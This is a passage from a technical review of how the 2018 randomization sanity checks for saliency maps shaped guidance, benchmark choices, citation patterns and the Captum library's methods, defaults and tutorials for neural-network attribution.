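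Molnar also says that the tests have been criticized, citing a 2020 paper by Tomsett and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. But that paper is about metrics for scoring saliency maps, such as measures of faithfulness, not the randomization tests. Tomsett and colleagues checked whether a metric ranks attribution methods the same way from one image to the next, and whether different metrics for the same property agree, and found the metrics unreliable. This is a good reason to distrust a ranking based on a single faithfulness score, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that Guided Backpropagation ignores the upper layers.

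The clearest example of the tests changing advice is in brain imaging. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) write that researchers initially adopted Guided Backpropagation, but that it later showed severe defects. They advise against using it or Guided Grad-CAM, and cite Adebayo and colleagues as their reason.

For brain scans, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suggest starting with the gradient or Grad-CAM. Both passed the randomization tests, which ruled out two other candidates, but the reasons given for choosing them are practical. They are easy to implement, fast, and common in the field, with few or no settings to tune. Occlusion does poorly on several of these criteria, since it is slow on large scans and its results depend on the size and type of the patch.

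One of their criteria is hard to reconcile with the warning. They admit that Guided Backpropagation was popular despite its faults, yet they consider a widely used method a good first choice. A field that follows this advice will tend to keep its existing methods unless a well-known paper has discredited them.

They also repeat the original 2018 claim that the Guided Backpropagation maps did not depend on training at all, two years after Sixt and colleagues traced part of that result to a software bug. The warning holds without this claim, which is stronger than the evidence supports.

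The tests also changed how Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues read other people's experiments. In 2019, Eitel and Ritter trained the same Alzheimer's classifier ten times and compared the maps from four methods across the runs. LRP and Guided Backpropagation were the most consistent, and Eitel and Ritter counted this in their favor. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that a method would also look consistent if its maps did not depend on the weights. Some of them had also found in earlier work that retraining a network could change which brain regions it relied on, in which case the maps from a good method should differ between runs.

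They discount a second result for a similar reason. Böhle and colleagues had shown in 2019 that LRP distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people better than Guided Backpropagation did. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues did not consider this strong evidence for LRP, because the only other method in the comparison was Guided Backpropagation, which was flawed. The randomization tests thus weakened the case for LRP, although Adebayo and colleagues had hardly examined it.

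### Since 2023

In *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) present both randomization tests as a first check on any attribution method. Their only reservation is that a network needs a long time and special settings to learn shuffled labels. They don't discuss the objections to the parameter randomization test.

They also surveyed more than 300 brain-imaging studies and concluded that interest in Guided Backpropagation and the gradient was declining because of the two methods' limitations. They cite Adebayo and colleagues and the SmoothGrad paper, which is about noise. Of the two methods, only Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomization tests, so the tests cannot explain the whole decline. They suggest more tentatively that Integrated Gradients was gaining ground because of its strong theoretical foundation.

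Rahman and colleagues blur some of the distinctions between methods in their survey. In a list of common complaints, they mention methods that are insensitive to the model and cite the papers that introduced Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM paper also introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which did fail the randomization tests, but a reader who looks up the citation could easily conclude that Grad-CAM failed too.

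They also use Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM to show that ResNet-50 and Inception v3 can make the same prediction and have very different explanations. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are poor choices for showing this, because their maps depend little on the upper layers.

Rahman and colleagues recommend no single method. They advise researchers to compare several, train the network more than once, and ask experts in the field to check the results. They consider Grad-CAM useful for seeing what a convolutional layer responds to but unsuitable for interpreting the scan itself, because it doesn't work at the level of individual pixels. They also have reservations about Integrated Gradients, because tiny changes to an image can greatly alter its map. A year earlier, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues had suggested Grad-CAM to the same kind of reader. Their advice differed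 because the two groups wanted different things from a map, not because the test results had changed.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook based on a course at the University of Tübingen, has a section on evaluating explanations in its chapter on explainability.

In their 2024 technical review, Wang and colleagues describe several dozen methods and evaluation measures without recommending a method. They report that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the model's parameters or training data, and conclude that these methods cannot effectively help users understand a model. They do not mention any of the replies to the tests, although Sundararajan and Taly, Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues had published theirs by then.

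Their review also gives an example of how a method can score well for the wrong reason. Suppose a network mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the background. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet partly recover the input image, so they may highlight the dog. A test that checks whether the map falls on the animal would count this as a success, even though the snow caused the error. Ablation and randomization tests are at least meant to connect the map to the network's behavior.

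Wang and colleagues are also cautious about the usual argument for Integrated Gradients, because they regard axioms such as sensitivity and completeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They add that researchers have not adequately explained why accumulating gradients along a path should remove noise. They also cite a theoretical analysis which found that SmoothGrad, despite its name, does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function.

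More recent recommendations rely mainly on benchmarks. For example, Klein and colleagues advised against Grad-CAM for 3D medical scans in 2024, and Siegel and colleagues preferred SmoothGrad for brain scans in 2025. The warning about Guided Backpropagation has changed little since 2018, and the 2026 taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* repeats it. The recommended alternatives have varied with the data and the benchmark.

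### Warnings and recommendations side by side

The table covers the general guides and surveys. It leaves out papers in which researchers mainly tested or promoted a particular method.

| Source | Recommends | Warns against | Cites the randomization tests | Reports criticism of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montavon, Samek and Müller, early 2018 | LRP, with the z-plus rule as default | The gradient, as an explanation of the score itself | Published before them | Published before them |
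| Singh and colleagues, 2020 | Occlusion as a benchmark, and ratings by experts; otherwise a neutral list | No method in particular | Not in its comparison of methods | Not in its comparison of methods |
| Molnar, second edition, 2022 | No method in particular | Relying on saliency maps that are hard to evaluate | Yes | Yes, but the paper he cites is about other metrics |
| Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, 2022 | Gradient or Grad-CAM for brain scans, as a starting point | Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Yes, as the reason for the warning | Not in its discussion of the tests |
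| Rahman and colleagues, 2023 | Comparing several methods | LRP, and Grad-CAM for interpreting the input | Yes, as one reason for declining interest in Guided Backpropagation | Only that the data randomization test is slow |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | No method in particular | Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Yes, as the reason for the warning | No |

None of these authors recommends a method because it passed the tests. That is sensible, since passing is only weak evidence of quality.

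Omitting the criticism of the tests hardly affects the warning about Guided Backpropagation, because comparisons between classes also support it. But a reader who knows only the original tests might rank methods by how much their maps change under randomization, and so prefer the noisiest one.

### LRP from one rule to several

LRP's developers kept the method but changed how they applied it. The 2018 tutorial had suggested a single rule for nearly the whole network. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview* (2019), Montavon and colleagues instead recommended the basic rule near the output, the epsilon rule in the middle and the gamma rule near the input.

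They gave a reason for each choice. Near the output, many classes share a few thousand neurons, so their features are mixed together, and a rule close to the gradient handles this best. In the middle layers, the epsilon rule filters out small, noisy contributions. Near the input, the gamma rule spreads relevance over a whole feature instead of scattered pixels, which makes the map easier to read.

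Kohlbrenner and colleagues then measured the effect of using different LRP rules in different layers in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2020). They observed that LRP users had already settled on this practice, but only by looking at the maps. In their experiments, typical mixtures, with the epsilon rule in the dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, located objects better than a single rule did and produced maps that differed more between classes.

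Both papers came out after October 2018, so the tests could have influenced them. But they justify mixed rules by pointing to readable maps, object localization and differences between classes. Kohlbrenner and colleagues were also checking a practice that had developed informally, which makes it harder to credit any one paper with the change. At most, the case for mixed rules overlaps with the tests in substance, since a map that differs more between classes must depend more on the upper layers.

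Sixt and colleagues found that mixed rules helped on VGG-16 but not on ResNet-50, so advice based on older networks with several dense layers may not work for newer ones.

The brain-imaging guides include little of this. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe LRP's epsilon and alpha-beta rules as alternatives and do not mention combining them. They tell researchers to report the rule's settings, and they see some value in showing an LRP map next to a gradient map, because the LRP map measures contributions and the gradient map measures sensitivity.

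Yet they question whether LRP is worth using, since it gives the same result as gradient times input on ReLU networks. This is true of the basic rule and approximately true of the epsilon rule, but not of the alpha-beta rule that Böhle and colleagues used, so it is no reason to set aside their results.

Rahman and colleagues give formulas only for LRP's epsilon rule, but they call LRP's explanations unreliable in general. They object that LRP is equivalent to gradient times input and that it violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. These objections cannot both apply to the same rule on the same network, because where LRP equals gradient times input, it depends only on the function and its derivatives and so satisfies the principle.

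Their remaining objection comes from Kindermans and colleagues, who showed that LRP, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation can't produce the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model. Suppose the quantity to predict is $y$, and an unrelated disturbance $\varepsilon$ affects both features:

$$x_1=y+\varepsilon,\qquad x_2=\varepsilon,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=y$$

The model needs the second feature to cancel the disturbance, but that feature contains no information about $y$. An explanation based on the weights $(1,-1)$ gives both features equal importance. Kindermans and colleagues consider this wrong because they want the explanation to show where the signal is in the data, though someone who wants to know which features the model uses would consider it correct.

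This objection, too, applies to the gradient as much as to the modified backpropagation methods. A linear model has no ReLUs, so Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation return exactly the gradient. None of the three objections to LRP involves randomization or helps a researcher choose among LRP's rules, although that choice made a large difference in the brain-scan benchmark by Siegel and colleagues.

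## What citations and comparison lists show

The lists of methods in benchmark papers are better evidence than citation counts of whether researchers followed the advice against Guided Backpropagation, because the experimenters had to run every method they listed. A citation total can't show whether citations of the paper by Springenberg and colleagues fell after 2018, as one might expect if researchers followed the advice. Many people also cite that paper for reasons unrelated to saliency maps.

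### Totals and yearly counts

The 2018 paper on the tests, by Adebayo and colleagues, has been widely cited. A personal website lists 2,324 citations, without naming the database or the date of the count. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the paper tenth among the most influential papers from NeurIPS 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The ranking dates from March 2026 and counts citations in research papers and granted patents.

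Both figures are cumulative totals, which can only grow. Suppose researchers cited a paper 1,000 times a year from 2015 to 2018 and only 200 times a year from 2019 to 2025. Its total would still rise from 4,000 to 5,400. A newer paper cited 700 times a year since 2019 would have a total of 4,900, so the older one would look more popular even though researchers had cited the newer one 3.5 times as often for seven years. The Deconvnet paper had more than three years to collect citations before the papers that introduced Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad appeared.

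The difference between a paper's citation totals in the same database a year apart would give its citations for that year. That number would then have to be compared with the growth of the field. If a paper's citations double from 200 to 400 a year while the number of papers on attribution triples from 1,000 to 3,000, the share that cites it falls from 20 to 13 percent. Without yearly counts for the papers that introduced Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation, LRP, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, citations can't show whether any of these methods became less popular relative to the field.

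### What a citation can mean

Even good yearly counts would mix several kinds of citation. The most relevant citations come from people who ran the method. *Feature salience* (2026) cites Zeiler and Fergus because it computes Deconvnet maps for test images with and without a watermark, and for images of different brightness. But it does this to study how attribution methods behave, not to explain a model that someone depends on.

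Other authors cite a method because they want to outperform it. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) introduces new attribution methods and compares them with five "standard baselines": the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that better handles several objects of the same class. Authors who cite a method as a baseline expect readers to know it, but may not recommend it.

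Many citations only describe earlier work. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Guided Backpropagation in half a sentence of its overview of earlier methods, as a method that filters out negative gradients during the backward pass. Authors can write such a description without ever having used the method, and sometimes they get it wrong. In *Challenging the Black Box*, a study of attribution maps in agriculture and forestry, Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024) write that Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation change the gradient so that negative gradients can flow backward, when both methods actually block them. They tested neither method, so the mistake didn't affect their results, but a database still counts their citation like any other.

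A warning can also add to a citation count, though not always to the count of the method in question. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, describes Guided Backpropagation as an edge detector that doesn't depend on the model's parameters or training data. For this it cites Adebayo and colleagues, so the warning raises the count for the tests. (This is the original claim from 2018, without the later correction.)

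Finally, some people cite a paper for something else in it. Zeiler and Fergus's Deconvnet paper also introduced occlusion maps, and Nieradzik and colleagues cite it a second time for these, as a forerunner of RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records the change in the class probabilities. Others might cite the paper because, according to its abstract, its network beat the previous best model on ImageNet and, with a retrained output layer, set records on two other image collections. The paper also measured how much each layer contributed to performance.

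The problem is at least as bad for Guided Backpropagation, since Springenberg and colleagues named their paper after its all-convolutional network. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) mentions this origin when it describes Guided Backpropagation. Anyone who builds a network without pooling has a reason to cite the paper, regardless of how its saliency maps did in the randomization tests.

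Most citations of a paper can be unrelated to its best-known claim. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 papers that cited a 2006 article on ocean biodiversity. The article was famous for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048, a claim that its press release highlighted and other scientists attacked. Only 11 percent of the citing papers mentioned the projection. If a similarly small share of the papers citing Springenberg and colleagues did so for Guided Backpropagation, a change in the method's reputation would leave about nine in ten of the citations unaffected.

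Citations of the tests are just as mixed. In a single paper, Gevaert and colleagues cite the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues in four ways, none of which led them to drop a method that had failed. They cite it as evidence that a convincing explanation need not be true to the model, and that a method can satisfy attractive axioms and still be inaccurate. The second claim goes further than the 2018 results, which were inconclusive for Integrated Gradients, the best-known method built on axioms. Gevaert and colleagues also describe the parameter randomization test, but leave it out of their benchmark, and they credit the 2018 paper with VarGrad.

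The only reliable way to sort citations by meaning is to read the papers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) did this for one method on one type of network, the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The audit searched Google Scholar on April 17, 2026, for papers from 2021 onward that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. About 550 candidates remained after a first filter, but only 175 of them applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer. Some of the others may well have used Grad-CAM on a different network, but even the filtered list overstates its use on vision transformers by a factor of about three, and the full search results would overstate it further. The 175 papers also include those using variants such as Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, so the count for the original method is lower.

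Citations of Grad-CAM are also hard to count because it came out as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites it with the year 2016, *Position* with 2017, Nieradzik and colleagues with 2019, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* with 2020. A database that doesn't merge these versions will undercount citations of what is probably the most popular attribution method.

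### How rebuttals affected citations in fisheries research

It's also unclear how large a drop in citations to expect. In *Do rebuttals affect future science?* (2011), Banobi, Branch and Hilborn looked at seven fisheries papers that other scientists had rebutted in print. The sample is very small, but the papers were prominent. All seven had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011).

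According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, the seven original papers had received 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals 323. The originals averaged 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals. Banobi and colleagues concluded that the rebuttals had little influence on how later authors treated the original claims. Of the papers that cited a rebuttal, 8 percent presented it as support for the paper it disputed.

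"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" has over 2,000 citations, so it clearly wasn't overlooked the way rebuttals usually are. Anyone with a trained network can check its criticism by randomizing the weights and looking at the maps the same afternoon, whereas a dispute over fish stocks can last for years because nobody can repeat the conditions in the ocean. Adebayo and colleagues also gave other researchers a test for their own new methods, so even those who don't care about Guided Backpropagation have a reason to cite the paper.

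In fisheries research, published criticism barely affected the standing of the papers it targeted, which is a reason to expect little effect here too. A steady citation count for Springenberg and colleagues' paper after 2018 would not be surprising. It also wouldn't show that people had kept using the saliency method, because so many of the paper's readers wanted the network design.

### Which methods benchmark papers compare

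The table lists the methods compared in eight papers from 2020 to 2026. The number of methods includes some without their own column.

| Paper | Methods | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation | LRP | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gevaert and colleagues, 2022 | 14 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
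| Nieradzik and colleagues, 2024 | 5 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Klein and colleagues, 2024 | 17 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In a side experiment | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | 9 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Feature salience*, 2026 | 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *AGOP as Explanation*, 2026 | 5 baselines | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Playing the Network Backward*, 2026 | More than 12 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

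Guided Backpropagation appears in both lists up to 2022, in one of the three from 2024, and in none from 2026. Eitel and Ritter's 2019 comparison of four methods on Alzheimer's scans included it. Deconvnet is missing from all three 2024 lists but reappears in 2026. So the two methods became less common, at least in these papers, but much more slowly than one would expect if the tests had settled the matter in October 2018.

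These eight papers are not a random sample, and adding a few more could change the pattern. The length of the lists also affects which methods appear. The three papers that include Guided Backpropagation compare 14 to 17 methods each, while four of the five that omit it compare nine or fewer. A list of five methods has to leave out most of the well-known ones, whatever their test results. The exception is *Playing the Network Backward*, which omits Guided Backpropagation even though its gradient-based group alone has six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two recent proposals.

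Klein and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier evaluations of explanation methods on images and called four methods "evergreen" because they kept turning up: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. As late as 2024, Guided Backpropagation still counted as one of the usual candidates. This tally has the same weakness as a citation total, though, because it adds up studies from different years. It is also incomplete or slightly wrong, because Klein and colleagues write that none of the 18 studies had evaluated Expected Gradients, but Gevaert and colleagues had done so two years before.

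The reasons authors give for their choices offer little evidence that the tests influenced them. Gevaert and colleagues knew about the tests and still included Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, all of which had failed by then. Including them in a benchmark is sensible because if a measure scores a method with a known fault highest, the measure itself may be faulty, so a method's presence on such a list is not an endorsement.

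Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, explain their choice of methods in more detail. They trained networks to react to a hidden trigger in the image and checked whether each method found it. They left out methods that cover or alter the input, such as occlusion, which they considered unreliable and slow, and LRP and DeepLIFT, which they said violate axioms such as completeness and implementation invariance. Completeness is an odd objection to LRP, since most of its rules aim to keep total relevance constant. They cite Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation as early methods but don't explain why they left them out.

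They discuss the randomization tests as a rival benchmark, but consider them flawed because replacing the weights changes the model that the map should explain. A strange map could therefore result from either the method or the change. They also kept Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed together with Guided Backpropagation. Puzzlingly, they write that it guides Grad-CAM with the plain gradient. If they implemented it that way, they tested a different method from the one that failed in 2018. Otherwise, they dropped Guided Backpropagation but kept a method that gets all its fine detail from it.

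A change in network design, rather than the tests, could explain much of the pattern. Nieradzik and colleagues argue that earlier studies relied on outdated networks such as Inception v3, and they chose the newer ConvNeXt instead. ConvNeXt and most vision transformers replace ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that lets small negative values through. Without ReLUs, the standard rules of Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation return the gradient, so there is no point in listing them separately from it.

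The switch to GELU separates the methods in nearly the same way as the randomization tests, which makes it hard to credit the tests for changes in which methods are used. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed or did reasonably well in the tests, and they run on any differentiable network. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet failed, and they need ReLUs. If a list from 2026 includes the first three methods but not the other two, either the tests or the switch to GELU could be the reason.

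Many of the methods on newer lists are variants of Grad-CAM. Nieradzik and colleagues tested Score-CAM and Smooth Grad-CAM++ alongside Grad-CAM, and Klein and colleagues, *AGOP as Explanation* and *Playing the Network Backward* all include Grad-CAM++. The 2018 tests covered none of these variants, so researchers can't have chosen them because they passed.

Methods may also stay on comparison lists because they are convenient to run. *Feature salience* is the only one of the three 2026 papers that still runs Deconvnet, and it uses the Captum 0.7.0 implementation with default settings. Its Integrated Gradients, LRP epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP (another name for Expected Gradients) come from the same library. When one package includes all four methods, adding an old one to the comparison takes a few lines of code.

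## What software libraries offer and run by default

Captum's developers added Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet in 2020, more than a year after the randomization tests, and still offered both in 2026. But the Captum tutorials teach Integrated Gradients far more often than any other method, so someone who learns the library from them will probably never run Guided Backpropagation or Deconvnet.

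A library's default method is the one that runs when the user doesn't choose from those available. Tutorials affect the choice of method less than defaults do, but beginners often copy tutorial code and change only the model and the image. Captum's main interface has no default method, because the user has to name one, as in `IntegratedGradients(model)`. Its tutorials therefore have more influence than they would if the interface had a default.

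### Captum's releases

Captum works with PyTorch, a popular framework for building neural networks. PyTorch uploaded Captum 0.1.0 on October 9, 2019, a year after the tests. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, a copy of the project's release notes, this version offered the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods based on Shapley values. It also offered SmoothGrad and VarGrad through NoiseTunnel, a tool that can be combined with any of the other methods. It did not include Guided Backpropagation or Deconvnet.

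The absence of Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet from Captum's first release, version 0.1.0, may not be an effect of the tests, because Grad-CAM was missing too, although it had passed. The developers presented the methods in that release as general-purpose ones for any type of model and input, whereas all three missing methods came from work on convolutional networks. The release's README file lists both 2018 papers by Adebayo and colleagues among its references, but there is a simpler explanation for this. The README for version 0.9.0 labels each reference, and "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" is the reference for NoiseTunnel, presumably because of VarGrad.

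Captum 0.2.0 came out in about March 2020, judging by a March 4 screenshot in its release notes. It added Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM and Deconvnet, which Captum calls "Deconvolution". Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had failed the randomization tests in 2018, and Grad-CAM had passed.

| Version | Date | Main changes to attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | October 2019 | Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, VarGrad |
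| 0.2.0 | About March 2020 | Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion |
| 0.3.0 | Late 2020 | LIME and Kernel SHAP, two evaluation metrics, an option to leave out the input multiplier |
| 0.4.0 | Mid-2021 | LRP |
| 0.7.0 | December 2023 | Tools for explaining language models |
| 0.8.0 | About early 2025 | More gradient-based methods for language models |

In the paper describing the Captum library, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) write that Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet and occlusion were more popular in computer vision, where they originated. Popularity is a natural reason for a general library to include a method. Captum's README also mentions researchers who want to compare their own methods with existing ones, and they may need an old method even if it has a known fault.

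The developers knew about the failures, because five of them, who had all co-written the 2020 paper, published their own study of the tests in 2021. In it, Kokhlikyan and colleagues wrote that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not pass. Captum's list of functions still included both in August 2025, along with Deconvnet. The release notes record only one cut to Guided Backpropagation, and it was made for a technical reason. In version 0.5.0, the developers began to phase out one way of applying Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet and DeepLIFT to single neurons inside a network, because Captum had switched to a newer PyTorch function for intercepting the backward pass.

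The tests are more likely to have influenced the option to leave out the input multiplier. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result in 2018 largely because it multiplies by the input, and the 2021 study recommended comparing maps with and without the multiplier. However, the release notes for version 0.3.0 don't mention the tests and describe the option only as a way to obtain "marginal attributions", meaning scores without the multiplier.

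### Defaults within a method

A user who has chosen a method still relies on default settings. The example in Captum's README shows the default for the input multiplier. It uses a small network with three inputs, three ReLUs and two outputs, and explains the first output. For the first set of inputs, only the third ReLU is on. Its weights from the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, and its weight to the output is −1, so the gradient is $(-2,-3,-4)$. The inputs are about 0.296, 0.517 and 0.252. The README gives the Integrated Gradients scores as

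$$(-0.5922,\;-1.5497,\;-1.0067)$$

which is the gradient multiplied by the inputs. The README for version 0.9.0 has the same scores as the one for version 0.1.0, so the multiplier is still on unless the user turns it off. Most people who run Integrated Gradients in Captum therefore probably get the version whose maps still showed the object after randomization.

In the same network, the weights from the three ReLUs to the first output are −3, −2 and −1, so every signal that reaches a ReLU on the backward pass is negative. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet discard negative signals, so either method would give all three inputs a score of zero, even though all three affect the output.

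Captum's Grad-CAM can also differ from the method published by Selvaraju and colleagues, which ends with a ReLU that keeps only positive scores. The notes for version 0.2.0 describe this step as optional in Captum, but Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* presents it as a fixed part of the calculation. A map reported as "Grad-CAM, default settings" may therefore contain negative scores that the original method would have removed.

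For LRP, the choice of rule matters most, because only some rules produce maps that depend on the upper layers. The method is listed in the notes for version 0.4.0, but no rule is named. Users can also get a rule without noticing when they run a preset, such as the one from the iNNvestigate library that did badly in 2020.

### Warnings and metrics in the documentation

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* explains how Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet treat negative gradients, and says that people generally use them on convolutional networks. It doesn't mention the randomization tests. For Deconvnet, it links to the 2016 paper in which Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the method's pictures barely depend on the neuron it is supposed to explain, but it doesn't indicate that the paper criticizes the method.

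Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, a guide for users choosing a method, compares methods by the models they work on, their memory use, the number of passes through the network, and whether they need a baseline. On these criteria, Guided Backpropagation looks equal to the gradient and more convenient than Integrated Gradients. It needs one forward and backward pass per image and no baseline, while Integrated Gradients with 200 steps needs 200 passes and a baseline. The only caution listed for Guided Backpropagation is that it makes sense only for networks with ReLUs.

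Captum's *FAQ* also describes a technical limit on Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet. Both methods intercept the backward pass at each ReLU, which requires each ReLU to be defined as a separate module of the network. If the ReLU is a plain function call, the methods "will not work appropriately". Captum would then have nothing to intercept and would presumably return the ordinary gradient, labeled as Guided Backpropagation or Deconvnet.

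According to the FAQ, the developers choose among new methods that other people propose for the library by considering publication history, quantitative and qualitative evaluation, and citations, among other things. An evaluation could include a randomization test, but they don't require one. Counting citations favors methods that are already well known.

Their answer to unreliable explanations was to add metrics. In their 2020 paper, Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues for the statement that visual explanations can be misleading. They then introduce two measures that had come from other researchers, infidelity and maximum sensitivity. Infidelity checks whether a map predicts how the output changes when the input changes slightly. For a model $F$, a map $\Phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input, it is

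$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi(x)-(F(x)-F(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

A lower value is better. Take $F(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}(x_1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ at the input $(1,1)$. The gradient is $(1,-1)$, but Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signal and returns $(1,0)$. If the second input falls by 0.1, the output rises by 0.1. The gradient predicts this exactly, while Guided Backpropagation predicts no change, which gives a squared error of 0.01. Infidelity can thus expose one fault of Guided Backpropagation, at least in a small network. (The 2020 paper nevertheless groups Guided Backpropagation with the methods that describe how the output responds to slight changes.)

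Maximum sensitivity measures how much the map itself changes when the input changes slightly:

$$\text{SENS}=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert}$$

Lower is again better, so a program that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score of zero.

Infidelity and maximum sensitivity cannot replace a randomization test, because each is computed on a single network and does not compare a trained network with a random one. In the developers' 2021 figures for Integrated Gradients, randomizing the last layer of an Inception network lowered average infidelity over ten images from 2.84 to 0.06, which counts as an improvement, and left maximum sensitivity at 0.289. These scores may still be correct, since a map can describe a random network accurately. But a user who checks only these two metrics will not find out whether the map depends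 on what the network learned.

### What the tutorials teach

Captum's website listed 19 tutorials in September 2026, with a short description of each. Seven of the descriptions name Integrated Gradients, including the one for beginners. LRP, Grad-CAM, occlusion and NoiseTunnel each appear in one. None names Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet or Guided Grad-CAM. (One tutorial uses "a variety of attribution methods" without listing them in its description, so the count may be slightly incomplete.)

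PyTorch's introduction to the Captum library, *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021), uses Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM to explain a classifier's prediction for a photo of a cat. For Integrated Gradients, the code averages over 200 steps and draws only the positive scores. According to the text, readers should then see the strongest signal around the cat.

Adebayo and colleagues had warned about this kind of visual check. Leaving out the negative scores also hides some of the sign changes that randomization causes in Integrated Gradients maps. The tutorial avoids the methods that failed, but it teaches people to judge a map by whether it shows the object.

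Captum also had a visual tool, Captum Insights, in which users picked a method from a menu. According to Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum*, the tool supported only Integrated Gradients at launch. Version 0.2.0 added the gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet, and version 0.3.0 added occlusion and feature ablation, which replaces features one at a time or in groups. A screenshot in the 2020 paper shows Integrated Gradients selected, so it may have remained the default. The developers retired the tool after version 0.8.0.

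The table shows how Captum treated the main methods. The last column counts the tutorial descriptions that name each one.

| Method | Result in the randomization tests | Added to Captum | Added to Captum Insights | Tutorial descriptions (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | 0.1.0 | 0.2.0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | No clear verdict | 0.1.0 | 0.1.0 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | 0.2.0 | Not in the release notes | 1 |
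| Guided Backpropagation | Failed | 0.2.0 | 0.2.0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | Failed | 0.2.0 | 0.2.0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed | 0.2.0 | Not in the release notes | 0 |
| LRP | Depends on the rule | 0.4.0 | Not in the release notes | 1 |

The emphasis on Integrated Gradients more likely goes back to the start of the project than to the randomization tests. If the tests had guided these choices, the gradient and Grad-CAM would probably be the most prominent methods. But no tutorial description names the gradient, and the menu in Captum Insights offered Guided Backpropagation and apparently not Grad-CAM. In the acknowledgements of the 2020 paper, the developers thank a colleague for early discussions about model interpretability and Integrated Gradients. The method also works on text, images and tables, which suits a library for every kind of model.

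### Language models and a stated reason

Captum's developers did cite the tests when they explained a later shift towards methods that alter the input and observe the output. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents the tools in version 0.7.0, which focus on these methods. In the paper's example, a language model suggests hobbies for Dave, described in the prompt as a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. To find out how much the city matters, the user can replace "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and see how the probability of "playing golf" changes.

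They cite Adebayo and colleagues for earlier findings of limitations in attribution methods, particularly gradient-based ones. They consider methods that alter the input easier to justify, because the scores come directly from the model's outputs. But they warn that an altered sentence may be unlike normal text, so the model's output for it may not be reliable. Their tools therefore let the user swap one city for another instead of deleting a word.

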